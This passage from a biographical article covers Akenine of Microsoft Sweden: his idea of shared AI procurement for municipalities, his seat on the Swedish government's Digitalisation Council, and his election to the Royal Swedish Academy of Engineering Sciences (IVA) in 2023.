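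This last suggestion is his most distinctive position and the most open to dispute. Sweden has 290 municipalities, and many do the same work. If each one buys its own AI system to sort applications for home care, the country repeatedly pays for the same legal review and tests, which a small municipality may not be able to afford. But a mistake in a shared system affects every municipality that uses it, and separate buyers can try different solutions and compare the results. A single large contract would also favor a supplier of Microsoft's size over a local firm. Akenine put the idea cautiously and did not say who should have control or over what.

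Sweden's position came up again in the HiQ podcast, which was online by October 2025. HiQ said the conversation would cover why Sweden risks falling behind if it does not take AI more seriously, how companies can go beyond efficiency to new business models, and what happens when digital infrastructure comes under strain. This description is HiQ's, so it is better evidence of the topics discussed than of Akenine's exact views.

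From 2024 to 2026, Akenine spoke mainly as Microsoft's representative, and no opinion article on AI under his own name is known from those years. His emphasis moved from whether people want the future they are inventing to whether Sweden will reach it in time.

### Advising the government

On 4 July 2019 Anders Ygeman, the minister for energy and digital development, appointed Akenine to the Digitalisation Council. According to Infrastrukturdepartementet (2019), Sweden's infrastructure ministry at the time, the other new members were:

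- Anna Eriksson, head of the Agency for Digital Government
- Anne-Marie Eklund Löwinder, head of security at the Swedish Internet Foundation
- Mårten Schultz, a professor at Stockholm University
- Gustav Söderström, head of research at Spotify

They joined five existing members, including Darja Isaksson, head of the innovation agency Vinnova, and Martin Linder, president of the trade union Unionen. Ygeman, who chaired the council, said its knowledge and expertise mattered for Sweden's aim to be the best in the world at using the opportunities of digitalisation. The announcement did not mention AI.

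The council advised the minister directly, since he chaired it, but the government made the decisions. Finansdepartementet's *Fortsatt arbete för Digitaliseringsrådet* (2023), a government decision, traces how the council's role developed. The government set up the council in March 2017 to coordinate its work on digital policy better. In June 2019, a week before Akenine's appointment, it placed the council inside the Government Offices and made it advisory. The responsible minister could appoint and dismiss members. An evaluation by Statskontoret, the agency that reviews public administration, found that the council had made it easier for the government to carry out and develop its policy, though this does not show what any one member achieved.

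Akenine's seat on the council brought him close to decisions that affected his employer. In the autumn of 2019, Ygeman's ministry announced an inquiry into how government agencies run their IT, including the legal conditions for using private suppliers. Nothing suggests that Akenine influenced the inquiry, and without anyone from the industry, the council would have lacked useful knowledge. But he gave his advice while working for a company with an obvious interest in the inquiry's outcome.

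Akenine left the council in 2023, but the exact date and reason are not known. Its mandate was due to end on 31 December that year, but in May the government extended it to the end of 2026 at the latest, so his departure was not due to the council closing.

### The list of 50 and the academy

In 2022 Akenine was on a list of the 50 most influential people in Swedish tech. The publisher IDG and the industry association TechSverige compiled the list, according to Swetugg's speaker biography. It covered the whole technology sector, and no reason for his inclusion is on record, so it cannot count as recognition for his work on AI.

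His election to IVA in December 2023 carries more weight, because the academy's 12 divisions propose candidates and its assembly makes the final choice. Akenine was one of 40 new fellows and joined the Information Technology Division. In his entry, IVA introduced him as national technology officer at Microsoft Sweden "and author", without naming any of his books or mentioning AI. The academy's chair, Marcus Wallenberg, and its president, Tuula Teeri, said in a joint statement that the 40 fellows would strengthen IVA on issues such as AI and sustainable development. Another new fellow in the division was Daniel Gillblad, who had presented the AI Ethics Lab for AI Sweden in 2021. Gillblad's entry did mention AI, since he was by then chief of AI at the security company Recorded Future.
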